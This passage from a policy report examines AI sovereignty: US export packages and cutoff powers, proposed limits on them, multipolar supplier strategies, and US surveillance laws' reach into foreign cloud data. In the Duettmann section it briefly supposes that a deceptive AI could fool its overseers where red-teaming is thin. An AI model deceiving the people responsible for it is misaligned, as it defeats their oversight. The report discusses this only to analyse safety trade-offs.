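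The argument works only if switching is hard, which would also make it hard for a country that chooses the American stack to leave. If switching is easy, the country has less to fear from its choice, but Washington also has less reason to hurry. The difficulty of switching probably differs by layer. Customers can usually change models more easily than cloud platforms or data centres full of chips, so the advantage of being first and the risk of choosing badly are both greatest in infrastructure.

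Supporters also believe a Chinese standard would be worse. Kratsios promised buyers infrastructure with little risk of a "backdoor" (a hidden means of access) and models without "embedded political orthodoxies". Many democracies would trust American institutions more than Chinese ones, if only because American companies can, and sometimes do, fight their government's demands in court.

But the comparison also depends on what each country is selling. A Chinese open-weight model running on a ministry's own machines is safer from a cutoff than a hosted American model, but it may still give slanted answers about Taiwan. Governments could reasonably rank the two products differently, depending on whether they worry more about propaganda or cutoffs.

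The remaining argument is about scale. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. He considers complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country and warned that countries that wait for it will fall behind. He defines "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available.

CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) adds that large cloud companies can keep a service running through a disaster because they have sites in many countries. In 2021, the French company OVH's data centre in Strasbourg burned down. The infrastructure had no backup elsewhere, and thousands of customers lost data. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates later disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the region, which disrupted banks and payments. Emirati rules on keeping data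 inside the country had limited Amazon's ability to switch to sites abroad.

These are good reasons to keep copies in several places, but they don't support using an American company as strongly. The damaged sites in the Emirates belonged to Amazon, and a European provider could store its backups in two countries. Having many sites also doesn't protect against a legal order, which can apply to all of them at once.

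In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) makes a different case against every country building its own stack. He expects governments to justify the enormous cost on national security grounds, so that military projects crowd out work on health or education. He doesn't trust Washington either, and criticises it for seeking self-sufficiency itself. He would prefer agreements that require countries to share technology by default and to justify withholding it. Countries that accepted more transparency would receive more advanced technology.

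### Packages that advertise dependence

Some of the sharpest criticism of the export programme comes from people who want it to succeed. Just Security warns that packages carrying the American government's name will give advocates of domestic AI a "ready-made foil". An opposition politician in a buying country can attack the purchase without explaining who owns which server, because Washington openly promotes the packages as a source of American dominance.

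France had such a dispute even without the branding, after it put its Health Data Hub, a national collection of medical data, on Microsoft's cloud. Following years of controversy over possible American access to the data, France moved the hub to a French supplier. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that the Trump administration's talk of dominating, winning and locking "only validates fears of technological dependence". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) similarly criticizes the plan for treating the rest of the world as a market for either the United States or China to supply.

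The sales pitch is also hard to reconcile with some of the advice Washington has received. "They build it; it's yours," Kratsios said of American companies and their infrastructure. IFP advised Commerce to favour American-run cloud services in countries that are not close allies, partly because the provider can "revoke access if necessary". IFP wanted to prevent smuggling and misuse, but a government could use the same power in a trade dispute. GPPi raises the related possibility that Washington will offer restricted technology only to countries that buy the rest of the American stack.

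CNAS would keep the programme but change what it offers. It suggests subsidising confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to hide data from the cloud operator during processing, because some countries cannot afford the extra cost. It also wants the programme to offer American open-weight models and give local firms a larger role. In Honduras, for example, the Californian company MeetKai gained regulatory standing and access to the government by working through the state telephone company. These changes would make the packages more acceptable, but countries could also leave some of them more easily, which would weaken the lasting position that Washington wants.

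It is too early to know whether branding puts buyers off, since Commerce approved the first packages only in November 2026. The first project marketed under the programme, a data centre in South Korea, is a poor test because American companies already had customers there. Sales in Indonesia or Brazil would be a better one. The objection also concerns how dependence looks, since Washington would have the same legal power over the company selling a package if Commerce took its name off it.

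### Chavez's rules for Washington

Chavez, who held senior policy posts at Google and Microsoft, starts from that legal power. He calls the power to cut off access the "kill switch" and the power to monitor the "long arm". In his view, no contract can remove either power, and European ownership often can't either, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips and software. Only the US government can limit these powers, so he proposes rules for each.

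The United States could cut off an ally or trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, a serious security breach or stealing a model's weights. It would normally give notice, name the law it was using and allow time to fix the problem. It would try lesser measures first, such as slowing service. AI systems behind health care and other essential public services would keep running even during a full cutoff. If the concern was a model itself, Washington would have to choose the narrowest restriction that worked, unlike in the June 2026 order, which took two Anthropic models away from allies along with everyone else.

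Suppose American officials discovered that the Portuguese firm behind the Lisbon hospital's letter-writing tool was helping a sanctioned company obtain American technology. Washington can now revoke an export licence without notice. Under Chavez's rules, the firm would hear the accusation and could correct the problem. If it still lost access, the hospital would keep its service while it found another supplier.

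Data requests would work similarly. If American police wanted a hospital record, they would ask the hospital or the Portuguese government before going to Microsoft, and the hospital could challenge the request. Chavez wants this "customer-first" rule for foreign governments, critical infrastructure and essential services, and notes that the US Justice Department has recommended something like it since 2017. The rule would cover ordinary criminal investigations, including those that use the CLOUD Act. It would not cover surveillance of foreigners abroad under Section 702, because intelligence agencies cannot warn the people they are watching. For that surveillance, he would write existing safeguards into law.

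He suggests testing the rules in the export programme. Each deal would bind the American government to its limits and the companies to practical protections, such as customer-held encryption keys and a workable way to leave. Congress could later extend the tested terms to all American providers. Only allies and trusted partners would benefit, and only while they kept their own security promises. Washington would presumably decide who qualified, so it could remove a country's protection by first revoking its status.

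There is some demand for an arrangement like this. After the June order, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel to restore access for vetted allies and firms, and EU officials later made a similar request. Chavez concludes that allies may want access to the American stack more than they want to escape it. That may be true, but these requests don't establish it, because a government that has just lost its best tool for finding software flaws will ask for it back whatever its long-term plans.

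### Promises Washington has already made

Chavez's examples show that the United States sometimes limits such powers. After the Treasury's SWIFT searches became public in 2006, allied governments obtained European oversight of each request, limits on the use of the data and a means of redress.

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, went further. It requires American surveillance of foreigners to be necessary and proportionate, and it created a court to review complaints. The EU relies on the order for the agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. An EU court dismissed a challenge to that agreement in 2025, and an appeal is pending.

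The closest example in AI comes from the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed on rules for their partnership, and the American and Emirati governments later added security standards, audits and joint oversight. Most of these terms keep American technology from leaking. But the Trump administration also promised the Emirates access to American chips for as long as they kept to the security terms. In spring 2026 officials called the promise "ironclad".

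Qatar reached its own deal in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Two-thirds of them would go to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar accepted customer checks and controls on physical and remote access, but Commerce announced no assurance against a later cutoff. Both countries are also unusual customers. Qatar's deal followed a 2025 economic partnership that Washington values at $1.2 trillion or more, and few countries could offer anything similar in return for a promise.

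Chavez worries most that a president can easily withdraw such promises. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, but the laws that let Washington cut off a customer or demand its data stay in force until Congress repeals them. Chavez calls this "permanent power, temporary restraint". Biden's 2023 order on AI required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

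| Commitment | What it restrains | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance to the Emirates | Cutting off chip supplies | A change of policy |
| Executive Order 14086 | Surveillance of foreigners | Another president's order |
| The law Chavez proposes | Cutoffs and data demands | An act of Congress |
| GPS satellites without the degradation feature | Worldwide degradation of the civilian signal | New satellites |

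A law would therefore be much more durable than an order, but it would still need people to apply it. Chavez takes the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss officials, as a warning that a law must protect the adjudicators as well as the rules.

### Whether the rules would hold in a crisis

Any such law would still leave the United States able to cut off other countries' access. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, wants to make sure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, and the EU's proposed cloud law would keep some sensitive public work away from providers under foreign control. People who share her view can grant that Washington would follow Chavez's rules in ordinary years but doubt that it would in an emergency, when a cutoff could do the most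 damage.

SWIFT's history supports them, since the attacks of September 11, 2001 led the Treasury to abandon its restraint. The history of GPS is evidence against them, because the government kept its promise about the signal after the same attacks. However, that promise was fairly easy to keep, since degrading the signal would have hurt American pilots and companies too.

Keeping a foreign hospital's AI service running is also usually cheap, since the hospital pays for it. But American officials will see a risk in keeping it running if they believe that the model itself has become dangerous, as they did in June 2026. Chavez allows for a faster procedure in narrowly defined emergencies, but the president would probably decide first whether an emergency existed. Any court review would come later, though a hospital that had lost its service would need help within hours.

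The GPS case suggests a kind of promise that is harder to break. Once the United States had bought satellites that could not degrade the civilian signal worldwide, no later president could simply order them to do it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to give each hospital a working copy of the model to run on its own machines. American companies already do this with open-weight models. They would be far more reluctant to hand over the weights of a frontier model, because a thief could copy them, and the US government would probably object too. For the most capable models, the United States is therefore less likely to make this promise than a weaker one, even though this one would be the most likely to survive a crisis.

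Chavez accepts that Washington cannot promise never to use either power. He expects rules to make abuse rarer, because breaking a public and often repeated promise would have consequences for Washington. The rules would help in disputes over trade or minerals, where a government has time to weigh those consequences, and such disputes may be more common than real emergencies.

Chavez also urges Washington to act soon, because he thinks an assurance about AI has to come before Europe commits its money to alternatives. Europe was already building Galileo when the United States made its firmest promise about GPS, and the promise did not persuade it to stop. Europeans might draw a different lesson, since they accepted the promise, finished their own satellites and can now use both systems.

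## The case for several independent suppliers

Europe can now use two satellite navigation systems, and advocates of a multipolar AI ecosystem want dependent countries to have a similar choice of AI suppliers. Rules in Washington could make a cutoff less likely, but if those rules failed, a customer would have no other supplier. These advocates all use the word "multipolar", which can hide their disagreement about where the other suppliers should come from.

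### Four goals behind one word

Suppose the Lisbon hospital no longer wants to rely on one American model for its discharge letters. "Multipolar" could describe any of four ways out:

- **A choice between two giants.** The hospital could buy from American or Chinese companies and change its mind later.
- **A third pole.** A group of other countries, probably led by Europe, would offer a product of comparable quality.
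- **National self-reliance.** Portugal would train its own model and run it on its own machines.
- **Widely shared open technology.** The hospital would download an open-weight model, whoever made it, and run it without the developer's help.

These goals conflict. A third pole needs paying customers in many countries, and it loses them if each country builds its own model or downloads a free one. A government content to play the United States off against China also has little reason to pay for a third supplier.

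AI safety researchers use "multipolar" in a different sense. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The world could meet that definition even if every hospital rented its AI from companies in one country.

### Keeping both giants available

Many middle powers, countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China, would settle for having both as possible suppliers. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes Washington as pressing countries to choose quickly between American and Chinese technology. Many states have avoided that kind of choice for decades, and Chatham House expects them to keep trying. Hass (2025), a former China director at the US National Security Council, advises Southeast Asia against siding exclusively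 with one power, which he thinks would be dangerous and leave the region with fewer options.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that by working together they can keep "meaningful technological agency", including the ability to choose between American and Chinese systems.

Acting together helps countries mainly in bargaining. If ten countries each provide 2% of an American cloud company's revenue, the company might ignore a threat to leave from one of them, but all ten together could threaten 20% of its revenue. They might then get a promise of notice before any cutoff, or help moving their data elsewhere. The threat would fail if the company could win over a few of them with discounts.

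In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) also prefers partnerships to independence, which she considers unattainable. Each partner would contribute what it does well. Chatham House suggests that middle powers work with developers such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller models that cost less to train and run. It also accepts that a country may do well by picking a side, as the United Arab Emirates did when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American AI infrastructure project.

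A choice between two giants, the United States and China, is the least demanding of the four goals, and it protects a country only while at least one of them is willing to supply it. Both could decide to keep their most capable models at home, for example because those models are good at finding ways to break into computers. Even a country on good terms with both would then lose access to those models.

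### Europe's third pole

Many Europeans want more than that because they have stopped trusting Washington. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, says that "we do not have a reliable U.S. partner any longer". Cristina Caffarra, a leading advocate of European AI sovereignty, points out that Europeans would not accept foreign control of most of their roads, water and airports. Europe imports over 80% of its technology stack, according to Brookings. Its 2025 proposal for a third stack argues that other regions have reasons to want one too, because it would increase competition and offer a product built around democratic norms, with more transparency about how the technology works and who is responsible for it.

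The best-known plan is EuroStack, whose supporters want to invest €300 billion over ten years. They no longer aim for complete independence, but for "some space for European technology". Brookings recommends what it calls strategic interdependence, in which Europe would control the layers where it is already strong and use them as leverage. Strengths such as ASML's lithography machines would matter more to that plan than a European chatbot of mediocre quality.

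Brookings proposes bringing in partners such as Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Nigeria, but admits that EuroStack's supporters have not explained how to organise such a coalition or why its members should choose Europe over countries with proven AI. A Kenyan ministry that chose a European supplier would still depend on a foreign one. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how France has already looked for partners beyond Europe, working with the Emirates and India on shared AI infrastructure.

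Brookings adds that the coalition would ideally include the United States. American companies would improve the product, but if they also ran its cloud services or supplied its models, the Lisbon hospital would be as exposed to an American cutoff as before. Including the United States therefore makes much more sense for a coalition that wants common democratic standards and a larger market than for one that wants protection from the US government.

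### India and the New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to take place in the global south. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the summit as a showcase for India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, thought India was offering poorer countries a way to build their own AI stacks instead of using American technology.

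The summit's declaration is much milder than either description. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), as did the EU and a UN agency that funds rural development. The signatories support more affordable access to AI and "take note of" a charter on spreading it more widely. They mention sovereignty once, to say they will respect it, and use the word "voluntary" ten times. They do not promise to reduce anyone's dependence on foreign suppliers. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026) calls the declaration "very general" and the eleven documents that accompany it more concrete.

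According to CNAS, a declaration from the same month by delegates from over 100 countries defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain that phrase, so it is not evidence that 90 governments want self-reliance.

Developing countries have a separate complaint about how others use them. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that countries such as Brazil and Indonesia could become "data mines, testing grounds, or surveillance customers" for someone else's AI strategy. Vashistha's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) objects that most of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. A second supplier would not necessarily help with either problem, since two foreign companies can mine a country's data as easily as one. A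 country that wants a say needs to own part of the technology or have a vote in an institution that sets rules for it.

Small countries also want AI that works in their languages. Yew and colleagues cite SEA-LION, a model family from Singapore that handles Indonesian languages better than leading commercial models. South Korea also had a political motive. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which contradicts the South Korean government's position, and the answer prompted efforts to build Korean models. A national model removes a foreign developer's power to shape the answers people get, but it may give that power to the government at home. A Korean model that repeated the government's position would not be more accurate just because it was Korean.

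Self-reliance is barely an option for the smallest states. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI playbook for a forum of 108 small countries. Yew and colleagues read the playbook as redefining sovereignty for these countries, which would gain it by forming coalitions that combine their demand and talent.

### China's official version

Chinese leaders present their country as an opponent of monopoly. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI, saying the technology should not belong to just a few countries or companies, according to Parwaz Radio's *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens*. A year later, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He called for open-source technology and for helping poorer countries to avoid a "new historical injustice".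 He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American export controls.

Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He asked for "true multilateralism", which concerns how governments make decisions together, but he did not call for more independent suppliers. Governments could make decisions together while all buying their AI from China.

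On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed. Its purpose, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary mentions no duty to share technology or buy it from China. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI.

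The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University (2026) records that Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania were among those that signed two weeks later. Mchunu (2026) reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* that the count had reached 38 by November and that China had ratified the agreement. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The organization had not yet settled its leadership or internal rules when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* described it, so its influence is hard to judge.

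Indonesia and Brazil were founders but also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States, so joining does not necessarily mean siding with Beijing. Washington's November licence requirement for chips going to either country must have made a Chinese alternative look more useful.

Critics reply that Beijing opposes a monopoly it doesn't hold. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the popularity of Chinese open-source tools a rare opportunity to make the world dependent on the Chinese stack. She describes WAICO as a way to push developing countries onto that stack, but doubts it will succeed unless a broader range of countries joins. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, applies Xi's promise to respect cultural diversity to the case of Taiwan, which is building its own language model to rely less on Chinese data and models, and finds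 it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort.

The Nexperia export controls support the critics because they show China using its leverage. China's openness in AI may also not last. Schaefer notes that as models become more expensive to develop, Chinese companies have more reason to charge for them, and CNAS reports that Beijing has drafted export controls that could affect open-weight models.

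Still, a self-interested argument can be correct. The Chinese models that hospitals have already downloaded would keep working if Beijing changed its policy, though later versions might not be available.

### Duettmann's argument from safety research

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, reaches a similar conclusion without starting from any country's interests. Her essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Duettmann thinks many people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single project controlling this technology. They expect one project to dominate and consider that safer, because it could stop others from misusing the technology.

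A sole controller of the AI stack would be a single point of failure. One accident could do damage everywhere, and every thief or hostile government would know where to attack. One model for avoiding this is the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. It gives each component access only to what it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one component does not gain access to the others. Autonomous systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

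Duettmann also distrusts the people who would be in charge. She argues that absolute power attracts ruthless competitors, and that the winner could permanently impose values on everyone. Even a well-meaning organisation tends to drift from its purpose and block new ideas. Her example is institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. The example is slightly odd because there are many such boards, but in the United States they follow one set of federal rules, and a researcher who finds those rules unreasonable cannot easily work under different ones.

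Developers pay people to attack their models and find faults, a practice called red-teaming. Duettmann also expects one organisation to do less of this than a whole ecosystem would, which would make it easier for a deceptive AI to fool the people responsible for it. She adds that the public often finds problems in released models that the developer's tests missed. That supports wide access more than many controllers, because a sole controller could also let outsiders test its model. However, a controller without rivals would have less to fear from hiding what the testers found.

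She also thinks rival powers might start a war to prevent one project from taking over. But she concedes that many projects could spread dangerous capabilities and trap everyone in harmful competition, and says only that a multipolar outcome "might very well" be the lesser evil. Her case rests mostly on analogies, because neither kind of world has yet existed with AI this capable.

### Which arguments support which goal

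The national and safety versions of the case share three arguments: a customer that can switch suppliers is harder to coerce, rival suppliers expose each other's faults, and one supplier's errors affect only its own customers.

A government should resist a demand if giving in would cost more than losing the service. Suppose that the loss does H of harm a month, that a replacement takes T months to arrive, and that switching costs S. The largest concession the supplier can expect is then roughly

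H × T + S.

Suppose Portugal's hospitals would lose €10 million a month without their hosted AI model. If they needed eighteen months to build their own system, the threat of a cutoff would be worth up to €180 million plus the cost of switching. If they could move to another hosted model in two weeks, the threat would be worth about €5 million plus that cost. The alternative protects them even if they never use it, as long as the same government cannot cut it off too.

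Rival suppliers have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to publish them. An American laboratory would benefit from showing that a Chinese model gives slanted answers about Taiwan, and a Chinese laboratory could expose similar faults in American models. Both also have a reason to exaggerate, so customers benefit more when someone independent can check their claims.

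The third argument is that having several suppliers limits the harm from accidents. If an update made a model misread drug doses, every hospital in the world would make the same mistake if they all used that model, but only some would if hospitals used several different models. This protection depends on the suppliers' underlying models being different, because five companies that adapt the same open-weight model may pass on the same fault.

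| Goal | Makes coercion harder | Exposes faults | Keeps errors local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two giants | Yes, while they remain rivals | Yes, with some exaggeration | Partly, since each serves much of the world |
| Third pole | Yes, if it avoids the giants' technology | Yes, and it can check both giants' claims | Somewhat better than two suppliers |
| National self-reliance | Yes, for the layers the country owns | Poorly, if there is one national supplier | Yes, if the country built its own model |
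| Widely shared open technology | Yes, for copies already downloaded | Very well, since anyone can test a copy | Poorly, if most people download the same model |

National self-reliance does worse here than its popularity suggests, because it protects a government from foreign pressure but can leave citizens with one supplier that answers to that government. Duettmann's worries about corruption and weak testing would then apply inside the country. Open technology allows the best outside testing, but a fault in a popular model could spread to every country that had adopted it to be independent.

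### Protectionism and second monopolies

Opponents and some advocates suspect that much of the push for independent suppliers is ordinary protectionism. Brookings warns of "sovereignty washing", in which companies adopt the language of sovereignty to obtain subsidies and political influence. Proposed European policies include "Buy European" rules for public purchasing, which would help local companies whether or not they protected anyone from a cutoff.

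Calling AI "sovereign" can also hide a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Yew and colleagues describe companies selling "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres to governments. In 2024, Nvidia showed its investors a map of its sovereign AI projects around the world. Every project on such a map involves the same American chip designer, even if the map looks multipolar. Yew and colleagues compare these deals to the concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The host governments remained sovereign in name while foreign companies controlled the oil. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil is found only in some countries while AI can in principle be built anywhere. They recommend measuring how much technology a deal transfers to the buyer and tracing what happens to its data.

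The criticism that it would create a second monopoly applies most directly to China's plans, because a country that switched from an American stack to a complete Chinese one would still depend on a single government. It could also apply to a European company that governments protected from competition.

EuroStack's supporters answer that their plan "is not about closing the EU off from the world" and that they want trusted foreign partners. Brookings would also require private investors to risk their own money, so that companies could not depend on subsidies alone. These safeguards are reasonable, but they don't remove the need for some favouritism. A new cloud company needs customers before it can match Amazon, and few hospitals would choose to be among the first.

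How much a plan favours local suppliers matters more than whether it favours them at all. If Portugal reserved a fifth of its public cloud contracts for European companies, it would help to create another supplier and could still buy from the American ones. If it reserved every contract, its hospitals could no longer switch to an American supplier, and a European supplier could raise its prices or neglect its security with less risk of losing their business.

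## How much a supplier country can see

A second cloud company would do little to protect Portugal's data if both companies had to give it to the same government. How much data governments obtain this way varies by layer of the AI stack and is often hard to establish. Official statistics and leaked documents prove some kinds of access. Other kinds are legal but leave almost no public record, and for a few the only evidence is a rival government's accusation.

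A supplier country can see the most through its cloud companies and model developers, since chip factories never receive customers' information. To spy through chips, a government would need secret access built into them before the sale.

### Three American routes to foreign data

The Lisbon doctor's notes go to OpenAI's model on Microsoft's servers in Ireland. American agencies could try to obtain them under the CLOUD Act, Section 702 or Executive Order 12333.

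The CLOUD Act lets American criminal investigators demand data that providers store abroad. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, it applies to any provider with "minimum contacts" with the United States, so a European cloud company that does business there might have to comply too. Investigators need a warrant to get the content of files or messages, and the company can challenge the demand in court. If they suspected the doctor of defrauding an American insurer, they could ask a judge for access to her account, but not to every patient record in Portugal in case one proved useful.

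Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect communications without suspecting anyone of a crime. A special court approves the general rules once a year, and the agencies then choose targets without asking a judge about each one. A target must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The agencies give the provider an identifier, such as the target's email address, and the provider must secretly hand over the matching communications. A Portuguese trade official could easily qualify as a target, but a hospital doctor probably wouldn't unless her patients included someone like a government minister.

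Microsoft notes that a presidential directive forbids using Section 702 to give American businesses a commercial advantage. The directive protects a Portuguese manufacturer's designs better than it protects the trade official, because another government's negotiating position is an ordinary target of foreign intelligence.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the spying that US intelligence agencies do themselves, such as tapping cables abroad. It gives them no power to compel a company to help, and Microsoft says it would refuse to hand over personal data voluntarily.

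| | CLOUD Act | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criminal investigation | Foreign intelligence | Foreign intelligence |
| How the agency gets the data | Orders the provider to produce it | Orders the provider to help | Collects it directly |
| What a judge approves | Each warrant for content | General rules, once a year | Usually nothing |
| Whether the provider may tell the customer | Yes, unless a court forbids it | No | The provider may not know |

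The executive order is weaker evidence for the fear of supplier countries than the two laws, because any state with capable spies can tap a cable, whether or not it is a supplier. If the hospital moved its records to a purely Portuguese cloud company, an order to Microsoft would no longer reach them, but American spies could still try to break in, and might find it easier if the Portuguese company had worse security.

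### Section 702 after its repeal

The statute behind Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continues because orders already in force last until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court approved the current rules on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, so collection can continue until March 2027. Companies can't refuse orders because of the lapse. Yahoo tried to during a similar lapse in 2008, and the court ordered it to comply.

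Congress was still negotiating the future of Section 702 in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted to act before January, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms. Critics most want a warrant requirement for searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Even with that reform, agencies could search for a Portuguese official's messages without a warrant.

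If Congress does nothing, after March the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary engineer in Porto would have much more protection than now, but a Portuguese ministry would gain little, because FISA counts foreign governments as foreign powers. Two Republican committee chairmen have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

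A permanent end to the programme seems unlikely because the government relies on it so much. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The programme was also growing before the law expired. ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reported 349,823 targets for 2025, a fifth more than in 2024 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). The court had approved a new category of surveillance that year, aimed at the international drug trade.

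### What Snowden's documents showed

The best public evidence of how American agencies use these powers is still the classified documents that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, gave to journalists in 2013.

Some of the leaked NSA documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining emails, chats and files from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. One slide referred to collection "directly from the servers", which many readers took to mean that the NSA could browse the companies' systems at will. The companies denied this. Later official accounts described the Section 702 process, in which the government sends identifiers and the companies return the matching data. PRISM is therefore proof that the US government had large-scale access to selected accounts, but not that it had a copy of everything the companies held.

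Other documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart tapped private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States, without the companies' cooperation. Both companies responded by encrypting those links. The episode supports the view that American agencies want foreign data in bulk, but it also suggests that they couldn't get all of it by ordering Google and Yahoo to hand it over. Otherwise they would have had much less reason to tap the links.

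In the clearest case of monitoring a whole country, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for about a month, apparently exploiting access the country had granted for drug investigations. The *Washington Post* reported that analysts listened to less than 1% of the calls recorded in the wider programme, which could record all of a country's calls. The Bahamas has only about 400,000 people, so the same method would have been much more expensive in Germany.

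The documents are now more than thirteen years old. Companies encrypt far more traffic than they did then, and the US government has since adopted rules on necessity and redress.

### What companies disclose

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French permission. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. *Microsoft admits it 'cannot guarantee' data sovereignty* (Kunert, 2025) treats his answer as an admission that, by implication, applies to the whole European Union.

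The answer only confirmed that Microsoft cannot lawfully promise to disobey a valid order, which the CLOUD Act had already made clear. Microsoft publishes figures twice a year on how often it receives such orders.

Police rarely ask Microsoft about its enterprise customers, meaning companies, governments and other organisations. Microsoft's *Enterprise Disclosures to Law Enforcement* records 190 such requests worldwide in the second half of 2025. Microsoft handed over content in 45 cases, 31 of them to American authorities. Only three involved foreign customers whose data was outside the United States, one of them in the EU or a neighbouring trade bloc that includes Norway and Switzerland. The previous six months had five such cases, including one involving an EU customer that Microsoft identified as a US government contractor.

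Individuals' accounts attract more attention. American authorities sent Microsoft 115 warrants in the second half of 2025 for consumer content stored abroad.

Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* puts disclosures of foreign enterprise content to American police at 0.008% of all the demands the company receives. That percentage may understate the risk to a particular customer, because most of the demands come from police around the world asking about individuals' accounts. If consumer demands doubled, the percentage would roughly halve, but a Portuguese ministry would be no safer. The number of customers whose content was disclosed, three, is more informative and is reassuring enough by itself.

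In the first half of 2025 Microsoft also received between 0 and 499 intelligence orders for content under FISA, covering between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. We can't compare that total directly with the three foreign customers in the police figures, because it includes personal accounts, can include people in the United States, and counts each of a person's accounts separately. But it is so much larger that the small number of CLOUD Act disclosures is a poor guide to how exposed foreigners are overall. American law prevents Microsoft from publishing an exact count, and the company may never reveal that a particular customer was affected.

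AI developers report much smaller numbers. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. Content requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, and requests for other details, such as names and addresses, rose from 224 to 620, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025, for eight accounts, and complied with both. It reports between 0 and 99 national security demands for all of 2024.

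These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but they are growing fast as investigators learn that suspects confide in chatbots. They also show that the companies can read at least some conversations and must sometimes hand them over.

The same legal framework can also help countries that buy American services. Under a data access agreement with Washington, British authorities can send orders directly to American companies. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 British orders for content in the first half of 2025. Portugal has no such agreement and usually has to go through the US Justice Department, which takes longer.

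### China's intelligence law and DeepSeek

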